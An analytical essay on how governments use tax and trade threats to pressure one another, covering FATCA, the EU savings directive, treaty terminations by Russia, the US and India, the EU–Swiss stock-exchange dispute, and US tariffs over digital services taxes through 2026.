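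The new agreement has not yet taken effect, and it requires changes to Swiss law that parliament has to approve. In 2024 Switzerland's Federal Department of Finance expected it to take effect on 1 January 2027. By January 2026 the earliest date was 2028. KPMG's *Switzerland* (2026) reports that on 29 June 2026 the government delayed it again, to 1 January 2029 at the earliest. If that date holds, the move to the new agreement will have taken more than 14 years from the first decision. The IRS still receives data under the older agreement, so the delay does little harm to the United States.

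### How Luxembourg and Austria gave way

FATCA served only the United States, but it settled a dispute that EU governments had failed to settle for decades. Hakelberg's 2014 paper gives the fullest account.

The European Commission had been trying since the 1960s to stop people from avoiding tax by earning interest in another member state. Its proposals of 1967 and 1989 both failed. In 2003 the members adopted the Savings Tax Directive, under which they would automatically report interest paid to each other's residents. Austria, Belgium and Luxembourg insisted on an alternative. For a transition period they could tax the interest themselves, send three-quarters of the revenue to the client's home country and keep the client's name secret. The rate was 15% at first, so clients who faced a much higher rate at home paid less tax by staying anonymous. It rose to 20% in 2008 and 35% in 2011.

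Belgium switched to automatic exchange in 2010, but Luxembourg and Austria did not. They argued that clients would move their money to Switzerland or one of the small European states outside the Union. This fear was reasonable, because each country that gives up secrecy leaves more business for those that keep it. The other members could not outvote them, because EU tax laws need unanimous consent.

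In 2011 the member states adopted another law, the Directive on Administrative Cooperation. Under Article 19, a member that gives a country outside the Union wider cooperation than the directive requires "may not refuse to provide such wider cooperation to any other Member State". Trade treaties often contain a similar promise, known as a most-favoured-nation clause. If FATCA made Luxembourg send account data to the United States, Luxembourg would have to offer the same to France and Germany.

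The larger members saw this opportunity. In 2013 the finance ministers of France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom wrote to the EU's tax commissioner, Algirdas Šemeta. They announced that they were working with the United States on a pilot exchange system based on FATCA, invited other members to join, and called for the "effective application" of the clause. They and Šemeta also made clear that they were willing to enforce the clause through the European Court of Justice.

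The next day Jean-Claude Juncker, Luxembourg's prime minister, announced that his country would begin automatically exchanging information on interest income in January 2015. He said that "the Americans do not leave us a choice", because a financial centre could not cut itself off from American finance. He added that Luxembourg could not refuse the Europeans what it had to concede to the Americans.

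Austria resisted more loudly, with its finance minister, Maria Fekter, promising to "fight like a lion" for bank secrecy. On 14 May 2013 she and her Luxembourg counterpart refused to approve a stronger savings directive until competitors outside the Union faced similar rules, but they let the Commission open negotiations with Switzerland and the small states. Eight days later the leaders of Austria and Luxembourg joined the rest of the Union in calling for the directive's adoption by the end of the year.

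The leaders missed that deadline, and in December they postponed adoption to March 2014. By then Luxembourg's new prime minister, Xavier Bettel, was asking only for confirmation that the talks with Switzerland and the others were heading towards automatic exchange. The Union adopted the directive that March. In December 2014 it extended automatic exchange to a much wider range of financial accounts and gave Austria an extra year.

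Juncker's explanation is important evidence of American influence, although a prime minister defending an unwelcome concession has an obvious reason to blame a superpower. Hakelberg also checks whether domestic politics could explain the change. Luxembourg's public debt was only 21% of GDP, while its banks' balance sheets came to more than 24 times GDP, so it had little need for extra revenue and a great deal to lose. Both countries had coalitions of conservatives and social democrats. Both still said they preferred the old system, so it seems clear that they gave way without changing their minds.

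It is less certain how much Article 19 contributed to this. Neither country had concluded its agreement with the United States by May 2013, so the clause did not yet oblige them to do anything. Austria later chose Model 2, under which banks do the reporting themselves. Austria's lawyers could have argued that the state itself was giving the United States rather little, and no court had ruled on the point.

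Switzerland's conduct probably mattered just as much. It signed a FATCA agreement in February 2013, and by August it was publicly accepting automatic exchange as the coming global standard. A client who left Luxembourg would then have had few places to go. So FATCA made it harder for Luxembourg and Austria to refuse and reduced the business they would lose by complying. The other European countries benefited from both effects without threatening anyone's access to a market.

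### From FATCA to the Common Reporting Standard

The pilot that the five finance ministers proposed became the basis for a worldwide system. Later in 2013, the leaders of the G20, a group of the largest economies, committed to automatic exchange and asked the OECD to design a working model by mid-2014. The OECD produced the Common Reporting Standard (CRS). Navigant's *Combatting offshore tax evasion* describes the Model 1 agreement and the CRS as very similar, unsurprisingly, since the OECD had also cooperated on the American model.

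A bank that had built a system to find its American clients could adapt it to find German ones. The main difference is that the CRS classifies people by tax residence, while FATCA also covers American citizens who live abroad. The CRS also does not use a withholding tax to enforce reporting.

It is therefore a little puzzling that so many tax havens signed up. In his 2016 thesis, Hakelberg traces their cooperation to the American threat, which gave other countries an opportunity to ask for the same treatment. That explains why those countries asked when they did, but not fully why the havens agreed. A haven with few American clients loses little by reporting them and could lose most of its business by reporting everyone. The Cayman Islands had no equivalent of Article 19 requiring them to give other countries what they gave the United States.

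Some other pressure must have contributed, plausibly the G20's 2009 promise to act against jurisdictions that ignored OECD standards and the OECD's list of those that did. Liechtenstein, Monaco, Andorra and San Marino all adopted exchange on request in response to that pressure, which began a year before FATCA became law.

The OECD has since extended the approach to cryptoassets. According to The Block's *Switzerland approves 57 jurisdictions for crypto data exchange from 2028* (2026), 75 jurisdictions had committed to the new framework by late November 2025, and 53 had signed the agreement to exchange data under it. Switzerland has approved 57 possible partners, but before exchanging data it will check whether each of them keeps data confidential and meets the OECD's rules. The Swiss government also consulted on adding more partners for ordinary account data, and of the 33 responses, only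 the Swiss People's Party's opposed the plan.

### What the United States gives in return

The United States has never joined the CRS. It shares some data under its own agreements, but much less than it receives. Some partners get none, because their agreements follow a version of the Treasury's Model 1 under which only the partner reports.

Even the reciprocal version, *Model 1A IGA Reciprocal, Preexisting TIEA or DTC* (2014), requires less reporting from the United States than from its partner. If a French resident keeps $5 million in a Miami account that pays no interest, the United States does not have to report it, because the agreement covers an individual's US deposit account only if it earns more than $10 of interest in a year. If an American kept the same sum in a Paris bank, France would report the account and its balance.

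For investment accounts, the United States reports only if the account receives certain kinds of American-source income, so a French resident who held only Japanese shares through a New York broker would not be reported. The rules for companies are also unequal. A French bank must check whether Americans control a foreign company that holds an account, but an American bank need only check whether the company itself is resident in France. A French owner could therefore avoid a report by holding the account through a company in Panama.

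The agreement's preamble commits the United States to "pursuing equivalent levels of exchange" once the partner has suitable safeguards for the data, but it gives no date. Switzerland's new agreement will presumably have similar limits if it follows the template, so the Swiss may learn less about their own taxpayers than the word "reciprocal" suggests.

While the United States stays outside the CRS, it is an attractive place for other countries' residents to hide money, which undermines the standard that its own law helped to create. The practical argument for staying out is that the IRS already receives the information it wants, and a fuller exchange would make American banks collect data that American law does not currently require. Congress would have to impose that cost on domestic banks mainly for the benefit of foreign tax authorities, but a foreign government could have made the same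 complaint about FATCA in 2010.

Partner governments can do little about this under FATCA. If France stopped sending reports in protest, its own banks could face the 30% tax. A serious response would need a separate penalty that American banks feared as much, perhaps a European withholding tax, but Europe would then risk American retaliation.

### Costs, court cases and FATCA today

The Swiss government calls FATCA's administrative and financial burden on foreign institutions "considerable", even though its agreement with the United States reduces that burden. A bank has to check many accounts to find a few American ones, and a small bank may have almost none.

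Under the statute, the Treasury may treat such a bank as compliant if it follows procedures to ensure that it has no American accounts. This could cost a small bank much less than reporting, but Americans who live nearby then lose a place to keep their salary or get a mortgage, and most of them are not the wealthy tax evaders Congress had in mind.

Americans abroad who give up their citizenship have paid a fee of $450 since 13 April 2026, down from $2,350, according to *US tax filing deadline*, an IamExpat article by the tax-preparation firm H&R Block. They must also certify that they met their American tax obligations for the previous five years, file final returns, and in some cases pay an exit tax. Someone who only recently learned that they were American could find the five years of paperwork much harder than paying the fee.

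Opponents have had little success in court. In the United States, Senator Rand Paul and several Americans with ties abroad challenged FATCA and its agreements, but in 2017 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that they lacked standing. In Canada, two American-born women who had lived there since childhood challenged the law that implements Canada's agreement. The Federal Court upheld the law in 2019, and gave weight to the harm that the American tax would otherwise have done to Canadian banks and their customers. By that reasoning, the severity of a foreign threat helps to justify a law passed to avoid it.

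FATCA remains in force. The IRS was still revising its registration procedures in December 2025, and governments have continued to complete agreements. The agreements with Cabo Verde and Thailand came into force only in 2024, although the United States had by then treated Cabo Verde as a partner for almost ten years.

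## Withdrawing a treaty or a recognition decision

Congress created a new tax to put pressure on foreign banks, but a government can also threaten to withdraw something it already grants, such as a tax treaty or a decision that accepts another country's financial rules as equivalent to its own. Russia raised its taxes on payments to Cyprus, Malta and Luxembourg by threatening to end its tax treaties with them. The European Union had much less success when it stopped recognising Switzerland's stock exchanges, because the Swiss government had already prepared a way around the penalty.

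### What a tax treaty is worth

A tax treaty protects investors from paying full tax twice on the same income. Suppose a Russian company pays €1 million of interest to a Dutch lender that owes €250,000 of Dutch tax on it. If a treaty limits Russia's withholding tax to 15%, Russia takes €150,000, the lender subtracts that from its Dutch bill, and the total is still €250,000. Without a treaty, Russia takes its ordinary 20%, or €200,000. The Government of the Netherlands' *Unilateral termination of double tax treaty* (2021) explains that the lender can no longer subtract this amount. It therefore pays €450,000 in total.

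The treaty costs Russia some revenue, but it makes borrowing abroad cheaper for Russian companies and gives Russian investors the same protection in the Netherlands.

Either government can usually end a treaty alone, but only after a notice period. According to EY (2021), the treaty between Russia and the Netherlands required notice at least six months before the end of a calendar year. Notice given in June therefore took effect the next January, and waiting until July would have delayed that by a year.

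Losing a treaty does the most damage to a jurisdiction that depends on routing other people's investments. Suppose an investor owns a Russian factory through a company in Cyprus, purely because the Cypriot treaty lowers the tax on dividends. If the treaty ends, the investor can, with some legal work, move the holding company to another country that has a similar treaty with Russia, and Cyprus loses all the business that the company brought. A Dutch manufacturer with its own factory in Russia would pay more tax if the Dutch treaty ended, but it would still have other reasons to be based in the Netherlands.

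A routing centre also has little counter-leverage (harm it can do in return), because much of the money passing through it belongs to people elsewhere. If the sender carries out its threat, it collects more tax on the payments that continue. Its gain $g$ can therefore exceed the cost $k$, which makes the threat credible unless the sender's own companies depend on the route.

| Sender and target | What the sender wanted | What the target could lose | Outcome | Cost to the sender |
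|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Netherlands Antilles, 1987 | A new treaty | Its business of channelling bond interest | The United States ended most of the treaty but kept the interest exemption | High for American companies that had borrowed through the islands |
| India and Mauritius, 2016 | The right to tax gains on Indian shares | Its business of channelling investment into India | Mauritius agreed, with a long transition | Some risk of losing foreign investment |
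| Russia and Cyprus, Malta and Luxembourg, 2020 | A 15% tax on dividends and interest | The whole treaty | All three agreed | Low |
| Russia and the Netherlands, 2020–21 | The same tax | The whole treaty | The Netherlands refused and lost the treaty | Some risk to Dutch investment in Russia |
| United States and Hungary, 2022 | Disputed | Lower American tax on payments to Hungary | The treaty ended | Probably low |

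### American bonds in the Netherlands Antilles

The United States used to charge a 30% withholding tax on the interest its companies paid to foreigners. FEE, an American free-market foundation, explains that companies selling bonds abroad usually promised a fixed amount after tax, so they had to cover the tax themselves. A company that promised investors 7% would have had to pay 10%.

The Netherlands Antilles, a group of Dutch islands in the Caribbean, offered a way around this. The American tax treaty with the Netherlands had covered the islands since 1955 and exempted interest paid there. An American company could set up a subsidiary on the islands to sell bonds to foreign investors and lend the money to its parent. By the mid-1980s, almost every major American corporation was paying interest to such a subsidiary, according to the Mercatus Center, a research centre in Virginia.

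The two sides were already renegotiating the treaty in March 1983, as the title of the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Department Announces Status Of Income Tax Treaty Negotiations With Netherlands Antilles* (1983) shows. They signed a replacement in August 1986, but the Dutch government's treaty database gives no date of entry into force (Verdragenbank, *Convention between the Government of the Kingdom of the Netherlands*, 1986). On 29 June 1987, the United States announced that it would end the old treaty's application to the islands in January 1988. Eleven days later, the Treasury announced that the interest exemption would stay (Blum, *New U.S.-Netherlands income tax treaty continues Netherlands Antilles interest exemption*).

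The usual explanation for this reversal is alarm in the bond market. The Treasury had threatened American borrowers as well as the islands, because American companies were still paying interest through the islands on bonds they had sold years earlier. Without the exemption, they would have had to pay the 30% tax or find a way to repay the bonds early, and early repayment would have deprived investors of interest they were counting on.

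The rest of the treaty ended on schedule, but the exemption lasted much longer. Clinton (1996), in *Message to the Congress Transmitting the Netherlands-United States Tax Protocol*, did not ask the Senate to approve a narrower version until January 1996. Termination probably had less effect on the islands' offshore industry than the Mercatus Center claims. It writes that termination almost destroyed the industry overnight, but the bond business relied on the part of the treaty that survived. In 1984, Congress had also abolished the withholding tax on most new bonds sold to foreigners, so companies already had less reason to use the islands.

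### India's long negotiation with Mauritius

Under a treaty signed in 1982, India could not tax a Mauritian company's profit from selling Indian shares, and Mauritius did not tax it either. Investors from other countries therefore bought Indian shares through Mauritius. Some Indians probably did the same, sending money to Mauritius and bringing it back disguised as foreign investment, a practice called round-tripping.

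On 10 May 2016 the two governments agreed that India could tax these gains. The change applied only to shares bought from 1 April 2017, and India would charge no more than half its normal rate until the end of March 2019, according to Zee Business' *CBDT notifies protocol for amendment of trade between India, Mauritius*. To qualify for the lower rate, a Mauritian company had to be more than a postal address and spend at least 2.7 million Indian rupees a year on the island, which EY (2016) estimated to be about $39,000.

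It is unclear how much of this India achieved by pressure. India could presumably have ended the treaty by giving notice, but the talks took about a decade, according to DeshGujarat's *India to tax investments through Mauritius from April 2017*. That suggests India either made no serious threat to leave or made one that Mauritius did not believe. India may well have worried that a sudden termination would frighten away investors already in its markets. Exempting their existing shares reassured them and made the change easier for Mauritius to accept.

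India also dealt with the most obvious alternative route, which ran through Singapore. India's treaty with Singapore exempted similar gains only while the Mauritian treaty did, so changing the Mauritian treaty threatened that exemption too.

### Russia's terms for four countries

Russia was much less patient. In March 2020 President Vladimir Putin announced higher taxes on dividends and interest leaving through "transit" countries, and threatened to end the tax treaty of any country that objected (International Tax Review). Russia's first four targets were Cyprus, Malta, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. The Dutch government thought Russia had chosen them based on how much money flowed to them. Russia wanted to raise its withholding tax to 15%, from what had generally been 5% on dividends and zero on interest, according to the Dutch firm Foederer.

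Cyprus, Malta and Luxembourg gave way within the year. According to a Mondaq article, they did so after months of difficult talks, once Russia notified them that it was ending their treaties. Another Mondaq article says Cyprus was in no position to bargain, though it obtained lower rates for some recipients.

Russia's assurance that other countries would face the same terms also reassured Cyprus. If Russia had put pressure on only one centre, holding companies could have moved to another. By approaching all four at once, Russia reduced the business that each would lose by agreeing. Luxembourg had similarly worried about losing business to Switzerland during the European dispute over bank secrecy.

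The Netherlands was harder to persuade. It had agreed on a different revision with Russian officials in January 2020, but Russia reopened the matter in August. Under the new proposal, listed companies would have kept the treaty's benefits only on strict conditions, and family businesses would have lost them entirely. Dutch companies would have paid more than competitors from other EU countries. The Dutch government offered stricter rules against companies with no real business in the Netherlands, but Russia insisted on the terms the other three had accepted. Its assurance to Cyprus probably left it little choice, because the others would have asked for any better deal it gave the Dutch.

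Russia gave formal notice on 7 June 2021, and the treaty ended on 1 January 2022. The tax rates in the Association of European Businesses' *Russia announces denunciation of DTT with the Netherlands* (2021) help to explain the Dutch refusal. Without a treaty, Russia would withhold 15% from dividends, the same as the general rate under the terms it was offering. The refusal therefore made little difference to the tax on dividends for many Dutch companies with Russian subsidiaries. Lenders had more to lose, because they would pay 20% on interest instead of 15% and could no longer subtract it from their Dutch tax.

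The three countries that yielded depended most on routing money, which fits the idea that such places are the easiest to threaten. But the Netherlands also routed a lot of money, so its size and its many real investors in Russia probably mattered more than whether it routed money at all. We cannot tell whether Russia gained or lost by ending the Dutch treaty, because it invaded Ukraine less than two months later and foreign investment collapsed for reasons unrelated to the treaty.

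### Hungary and the minimum tax

On 8 July 2022 the United States notified Hungary that it was ending their 1979 tax treaty. Weeks earlier, Hungary had vetoed an EU law to introduce Pillar Two, the internationally agreed 15% minimum tax on large multinational companies. The Treasury instead objected that Hungary had cut its corporate tax rate to 9%, against 21% in the United States, and charged no withholding tax on payments to non-residents. Hungary's finance minister replied that the real reason was the veto, according to Forvis Mazars' *United States responds to Hungary’s global minimum tax veto*.

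The treaty lacked a clause to stop residents of other countries from using it. The two governments agreed on a replacement with such a clause in 2010, but the Senate never approved it because Senator Rand Paul objected, according to EisnerAmper (2022). The missing clause was a decades-old defect, so it hardly explains why the Treasury acted that July.

Hungary dropped its veto in December 2022, probably more because of EU money than because of the American notice. The EU was withholding funds from Hungary over corruption and the rule of law, and the veto ended as part of a package that released some of them. Hungary therefore knew what it would get by agreeing. It had no such assurance from the United States, and the treaty ended in January 2023 even though Hungary had dropped the veto. If the Treasury's aim was to remove the veto, it failed to make the treaty's termination depend on whether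 the veto remained.

The American threat was also slow to take effect. Under the treaty, relief from withholding tax ended on the first 1 January after a six-month notice period, so notice in July 2022 left the relief in place until 1 January 2024. If the Treasury had sent its notice nine days earlier, the relief would have ended a year sooner. Hungary also had support in Congress, where several House Republicans praised its "wisdom" in opposing the tax deal, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *U.S.’ Surprising Termination of Hungary Treaty Could Cause Angst* (2022). Hungarian ministers could hope that a later administration would take their side.

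The notice may still have added to the pressure, especially on Hungarian companies with American income, which now faced the 30% tax. The United States gave up little, because Hungary had no withholding tax from which American investors needed protection.

### Accepting another country's rules

Financial regulators often restrict where their own firms may trade. For shares traded in the EU, EU law required banks and brokers to use an EU trading venue, certain large dealers, or a foreign exchange that the European Commission had recognised as equivalent. Recognition saves a foreign exchange from following two sets of rules and lets EU firms trade where they can get the best price.

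To recognise an exchange, the Commission must find that the exchange's home country supervises it effectively, has clear rules on which securities may trade on it, makes companies disclose enough to investors, and prevents market abuse. The Commission makes this decision alone. It can set an end date, after which the recognition lapses unless the Commission extends it.

In December 2017 the Commission recognised Swiss exchanges for one year. *Last-Minute Christmas Gift With a Catch*, by the Swiss foreign-policy think tank foraus, points out that exchanges in the United States, Australia and Hong Kong got recognition without a time limit, and that a draft leaked that November would have given Swiss exchanges the same. The Commission openly tied any extension to progress on the institutional framework agreement, a separate treaty that would set common rules for Switzerland's participation in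 the EU's single market.

A year later, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/2047* (2018) found that Switzerland met all four conditions but extended recognition by only six months, to 30 June 2019, citing the state of the framework talks. Negotiators had agreed on a full draft, but the Swiss government wanted to consult at home until the spring before deciding.

The EU had a reasonable case for linking the two. Its member states had decided in 2017 that Switzerland should get no further access to the single market without common institutions, and foreign exchanges have no right to recognition. The method's weakness is that Switzerland could not satisfy the Commission by changing its stock-market rules, which already met the requirements. Other countries could reasonably conclude that copying EU rules might not protect their own recognition. If another country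 treated the EU this way, the EU might well call it coercion under its 2023 Anti-Coercion Instrument.

### How Switzerland escaped

The EU's trading rule applied only to shares that traded in the Union, so if Swiss shares stopped trading there, EU firms could freely buy them in Zurich. On 30 November 2018, seven months before recognition lapsed, the Swiss government issued an ordinance to bring this about. Foreign venues would need FINMA's permission to offer Swiss shares, and could get it only if their home jurisdiction let its firms trade those shares in Switzerland without restriction. SIX (2018), which runs the main Swiss exchange, said the ordinance was meant to preserve EU firms' access to Swiss trading.

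Recognition lapsed on 30 June 2019, and Switzerland applied the ordinance to the EU the next day. EU venues removed more than 300 Swiss shares, according to Global Trading's *Minimal Disruption In Swiss Equity Trading Volumes, So Far* (2019). About 30% of trading in Swiss shares had taken place on those venues, and most of it moved to Zurich. McDowell (2020), in *The only game in town*, reports that the SIX exchange's share of all trading rose from 37% in June to 52.7% in September. The rest took place away from exchanges. SIX's share of on-exchange trading, the measure its executives appear to have used, rose from about 70% to nearly 100%.

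Investors disagreed about whether this made trading more expensive. Virtu Financial, a high-speed trading firm, found that trading in small and medium-sized Swiss companies had become about 20% more expensive for its institutional clients. SIX found that the gap between buying and selling prices for those companies had narrowed from 0.204% in June to 0.189% in September. SIX had an obvious interest in reporting an improvement, but some fund managers also told McDowell that trading had improved. The price gap is only part of what a large investor pays, so both findings could be right.

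Switzerland's defence practically prevented Swiss companies from listing their shares on EU exchanges and made some takeovers of EU companies harder, according to another Mondaq article. The head of SIX also warned Reuters that the dispute might eventually discourage investment in Switzerland. But the immediate harm fell largely on European trading venues, and the Swiss government did not sign the framework agreement and abandoned the talks in May 2021.

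After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom recognised Swiss exchanges on 3 February 2021, and Swiss shares began trading in London again. Several of the venues that had lost business in 2019 were in London, so the UK recovered trade that the EU had given up.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/791* (2024) eventually narrowed the trading rule to shares with an identification number from the European Economic Area, according to the law firm Dillon Eustace. Swiss shares normally have Swiss numbers, so EU firms no longer need recognition to trade them in Zurich. Switzerland lifted its ban on 1 May 2025. The EU has still not recognised Swiss exchanges, and the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council to remove EU from stock exchange protection list* (2025) states that Switzerland will keep asking for recognition.

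The EU may still get a broad agreement with Switzerland. The two sides negotiated a new package in 2024 and signed most of it on 2 March 2026. Swissinfo's *Swiss Senate gives clear backing to EU treaty package* reports that the Senate voted 29 to 15 in favour of the package in principle. The Senate has since sent the central part of the package to the House of Representatives. The stock-exchange dispute probably contributed little to this progress, because Switzerland had made the penalty mostly harmless five years before the new talks began. The package also offers things that Switzerland wants, including places in the EU's student exchange programme and access to its health-security system.

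### What a target does with the warning

Slow penalties give a target time to reduce its loss. If it can avoid a share $s$ of the loss $L$ before the penalty begins, it yields only if

$$c < p(1-s)L + b.$$

Isla, the invented banking centre, yielded when it expected to lose $400 million by refusing and reporting would cost it $300 million. If a notice period let it avoid more than a quarter of that loss, it would refuse.

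Switzerland and Cyprus both had months of warning. Switzerland could avoid most of its loss with one ordinance, but Cyprus could not restore the low Russian tax rates by changing its own law. A long notice period therefore weakens a threat only when the target has a remedy, and the state making the threat should check whether one exists before it announces a deadline.

It is harder to judge whether making a threat publicly helps. Putin's public promise to end treaties with uncooperative countries made the threat more believable, because backing down would have embarrassed him. But the Commission's public deadline probably made the framework agreement harder to defend in Switzerland, where opponents could describe it as surrender.

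The sender may not discover how a withdrawal harms it until it acts. The US Treasury discovered the harm within days in 1987 and could still withdraw the most damaging part of its notice. Once the Commission had carried out its threat, it had no recognition left to withdraw and could only offer to restore it. By then, the country's main exchange was busier than it had been with recognition.

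## Threatening tariffs and retaliatory taxes to remove another country's tax

A government can raise, lower and suspend a tariff as often as it likes, whereas the European Commission had only one recognition decision to withdraw from Switzerland. Since 2019 the United States has threatened tariffs over digital services taxes, with mixed results. Canada gave up its tax within two days of a threat, while France has kept its tax for seven years. The United States won the broadest tax concession with a different threat, a proposed tax on foreign investors that Congress never enacted.

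### How a Section 301 case works

Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative (USTR), the government's chief trade official, act against foreign practices that are unjustifiable, unreasonable or discriminatory and that burden or restrict American commerce (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *USTR Proposes New Tariffs Following Section 301 Investigations Into Manufacturing Overcapacity*, 2026). A practice can count as unreasonable even if it breaks no trade agreement.

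France's digital services tax was the first to go through the whole procedure. It takes 3% of the revenue that certain digital services earn in France. It applies only to companies with more than €750 million of revenue worldwide and €25 million in France, according to *Trump threatens 100% tariffs on any country imposing digital services taxes* (Jacobs, 2026).

USTR opened its investigation on 10 July 2019, the day before the French parliament gave the tax its final approval. After opening an investigation, USTR must ask the foreign government for consultations, and it also collects public comments. It normally has 12 months to reach a finding, but it took less than five to find, on 2 December, that the French tax discriminated against American companies.

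USTR then published a list of French goods worth $2.4 billion, including sparkling wine, cheese and handbags, on which it proposed tariffs of up to 100%. Such a list puts pressure on exporters who have nothing to do with the disputed tax but have influence at home. It also alarms American importers, who can object at a public hearing, as they did in January 2020. The final list left out wine.

After a finding, USTR can impose the tariff or delay it while the two governments talk. In July 2020 it announced a 25% tariff on $1.3 billion of French cosmetics, soap and handbags, but suspended it for 180 days. In January 2021 it suspended the tariff indefinitely.

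USTR's case rested largely on the thresholds, because most of the companies above them were American. French ministers had also called the measure the "GAFA tax", after Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon, which made it hard to argue that it fell mainly on American companies by accident. France could reply that the thresholds applied to companies of any nationality, and that the companies above them earned a great deal from French users while paying little tax in France.

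American companies have also passed some of the cost on to their customers. Lautier recalls in *Taxe numérique à 0,055 euro le Go* that when the tax arrived, Amazon raised its fees for sellers, and Google and Apple did the same for advertisers and app developers. French businesses have therefore paid part of a tax that France aimed at foreign companies.

### The truce of 2021

France had made one early concession, when Macron and Trump agreed in January 2020 that France would put off collecting that year's instalments and the United States would hold back its tariffs. France resumed collection in December. By then USTR was also investigating digital taxes in ten other jurisdictions, including Britain, Italy, Spain and India.

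On 21 October 2021 the United States reached a compromise with Austria, France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom. The five could keep their digital taxes until an international agreement called Pillar One took effect. Pillar One would have let countries tax part of the largest multinationals' profits, based on where the companies' customers were. If a company paid more in digital tax in the meantime than it would have paid under Pillar One, it could deduct the difference from its later tax bills. In return, the United States ended its tariff actions.

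Pillar One never took effect, and the compromise lapsed in mid-2024. France had promised to give up its tax in exchange for a replacement, so without one it had no obligation to drop it. The tariff threat got France to negotiate and to delay some tax payments, but it did not remove the tax.

### What Canada received

Canada had less time to bargain. When Trump broke off talks on 27 June 2025, the first payments of Canada's digital services tax were due three days later and covered revenue going back to 2022. Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer had estimated that the tax would raise C$7.2 billion over five years. Department of Finance Canada halted collection and said it was rescinding the tax "in anticipation of" a broad trade arrangement targeted for 21 July.

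The two countries reached no arrangement by that date. On 1 August the United States raised its tariff on Canadian goods from 25% to 35%, although goods that qualified under the North American trade agreement remained exempt. Trump broke off the talks again in October over a television advertisement by the government of Ontario that quoted Ronald Reagan criticizing tariffs.

In the months after Canada announced it would drop the tax, its only visible gain was a resumption of talks, which soon failed. The United States might have treated Canada worse if it had refused. Most Canadian exports still entered under the exemption, which was worth far more to Canada than the tax. But Canada had asked for no American commitment in return, so it had no commitment to hold the United States to.

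Parliament completed the repeal only in March 2026, after the courts had struck down the 35% tariff. Canada could have abandoned the repeal at that point, but it presumably still wanted to protect the exemption, and the trade agreement was due for review that summer.

### The retaliatory tax that Congress dropped

The day before Trump threatened Canada, the US Treasury had given up another way to put pressure on countries with digital taxes. This was Section 899, a provision in the tax bill that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025. It would have raised American taxes on people, companies and governments from any country that imposed an "unfair foreign tax", which included digital services taxes and one of the charges under the Pillar Two minimum tax.

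The rate would have risen by five percentage points a year. A British investor who paid a 15% withholding tax on American dividends under the tax treaty would have paid 20% in the first year and 30% in the third, which is the rate for someone with no treaty. The House version would have let the rate keep rising to 50%. A Senate draft limited the total increase to 15 points.

Like FATCA, Section 899 used foreigners' American investments to put pressure on their governments. But while a bank could escape FATCA's penalty by reporting its clients, a British pension fund could avoid Section 899's only by selling its American assets or persuading its government to repeal the tax that triggered it. The cost to the United States was therefore higher, and many American businesses and investors feared that the measure would drive capital away.

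The threat worked quickly anyway. On 26 June 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked Congress to remove Section 899, because the other members of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, had agreed to exempt American companies from parts of Pillar Two. The G7 confirmed the agreement on 28 June, and the bill became law on 4 July without the provision.

The United States withdrew the threat before the other governments had done their part of the deal. Senior Republicans in Congress said they would revive it if those governments broke the agreement, which was credible enough because the text was already written and had passed one chamber. In terms of the earlier inequalities, the other governments knew that yielding would remove the penalty, because the United States had already withdrawn it.

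### Which minimum taxes still apply

The promise took effect through a package that the OECD announced on 5 January 2026, after more than 140 countries and jurisdictions had agreed to it. The package is called "side-by-side" because the American tax system is to operate alongside Pillar Two instead of under it. It exempts groups with an American parent company from two of Pillar Two's three charges for financial years that begin in 2026 or later.

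| Charge | What it taxes | Does it still apply to American-parented groups? |
|---|---|---|
| Income inclusion rule | Low-taxed profits of a foreign subsidiary, collected from a parent company higher up the group | No |
| Undertaxed profits rule | Any low-taxed profits that remain, collected from group companies in other countries | No |
| Qualified domestic minimum top-up tax | Low-taxed profits earned in the country that collects the tax | Yes |

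Suppose an American group owns a subsidiary in Isla, the invented banking centre, through a Dutch holding company. The subsidiary earns $100 million and pays 5% tax, so a 15% minimum leaves $10 million to collect (ignoring an allowance for staff and buildings). Isla has the first claim, through a domestic top-up tax. Before 2026, if Isla had no such tax, the Netherlands could charge the holding company under the income inclusion rule. It no longer can, so if Isla does not collect the $10 million, no other country will under Pillar Two, though the United States may collect some of it under its own tax on foreign profits.

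The undertaxed profits rule mattered most to Washington because it applied to profits earned inside the United States. If research tax credits brought an American company's US tax rate below 15%, other countries could have collected the difference from its subsidiaries.

A German or Japanese group gets no such exemption for its American subsidiaries, because the package depends on where the parent company is. The package also leaves digital services taxes untouched. Section 899 would have retaliated against both kinds of tax, but the United States accepted a settlement on only one.

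Hungary lost its tax treaty with the United States in 2022, soon after vetoing Pillar Two. But three years later, the United States was using the threat of a tax to get its own companies exempted from most of Pillar Two.

### The Supreme Court removes the quickest tariff

Trump had imposed the 35% tariff on Canada, and most of his other broad tariffs, under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The law let him declare an emergency and act at once, without an investigation or hearing. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck these tariffs down in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, holding that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs.

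Hunton's *USTR’s New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* (2026) quotes a warning from Justice Kavanaugh's dissent that the ruling "might not substantially constrain" a president, since other statutes also allow tariffs. The warning has proved largely right about the level of tariffs, but less so about their speed. One of those statutes allows an immediate tariff, but only up to 15% and for 150 days. Trump used it to impose a 10% worldwide tariff. Section 301 does not cap the rate, but it requires a case first.

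In July 2026 the administration replaced the worldwide tariff with Section 301 tariffs of 10% to 12.5% on 60 economies, after finding that those economies had failed to keep out goods made with forced labour. The same month, Trump announced an investigation into EU fines on American technology companies, as KIRO 7's *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* reports.

### The 100% threat of June 2026

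Trump made his largest threat against digital taxes after he had lost the power to carry it out at once. On 26 June 2026 he announced that any country imposing such a tax would "immediately" face a 100% tariff on all its goods. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff On Countries Imposing Digital Services Tax* quotes him as saying the tariff would supersede trade deals, "whether implemented, signed, or not". He had issued a similar warning in August 2025, when he also threatened to restrict exports of American chips.

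A day earlier, EU member states had approved their side of a trade deal with the United States, according to cash.ch's *Wegen Digitalsteuer-Plänen*. The deal, which did not cover digital taxes, would abolish EU tariffs on American industrial goods and cap most US tariffs on European goods at 15%.

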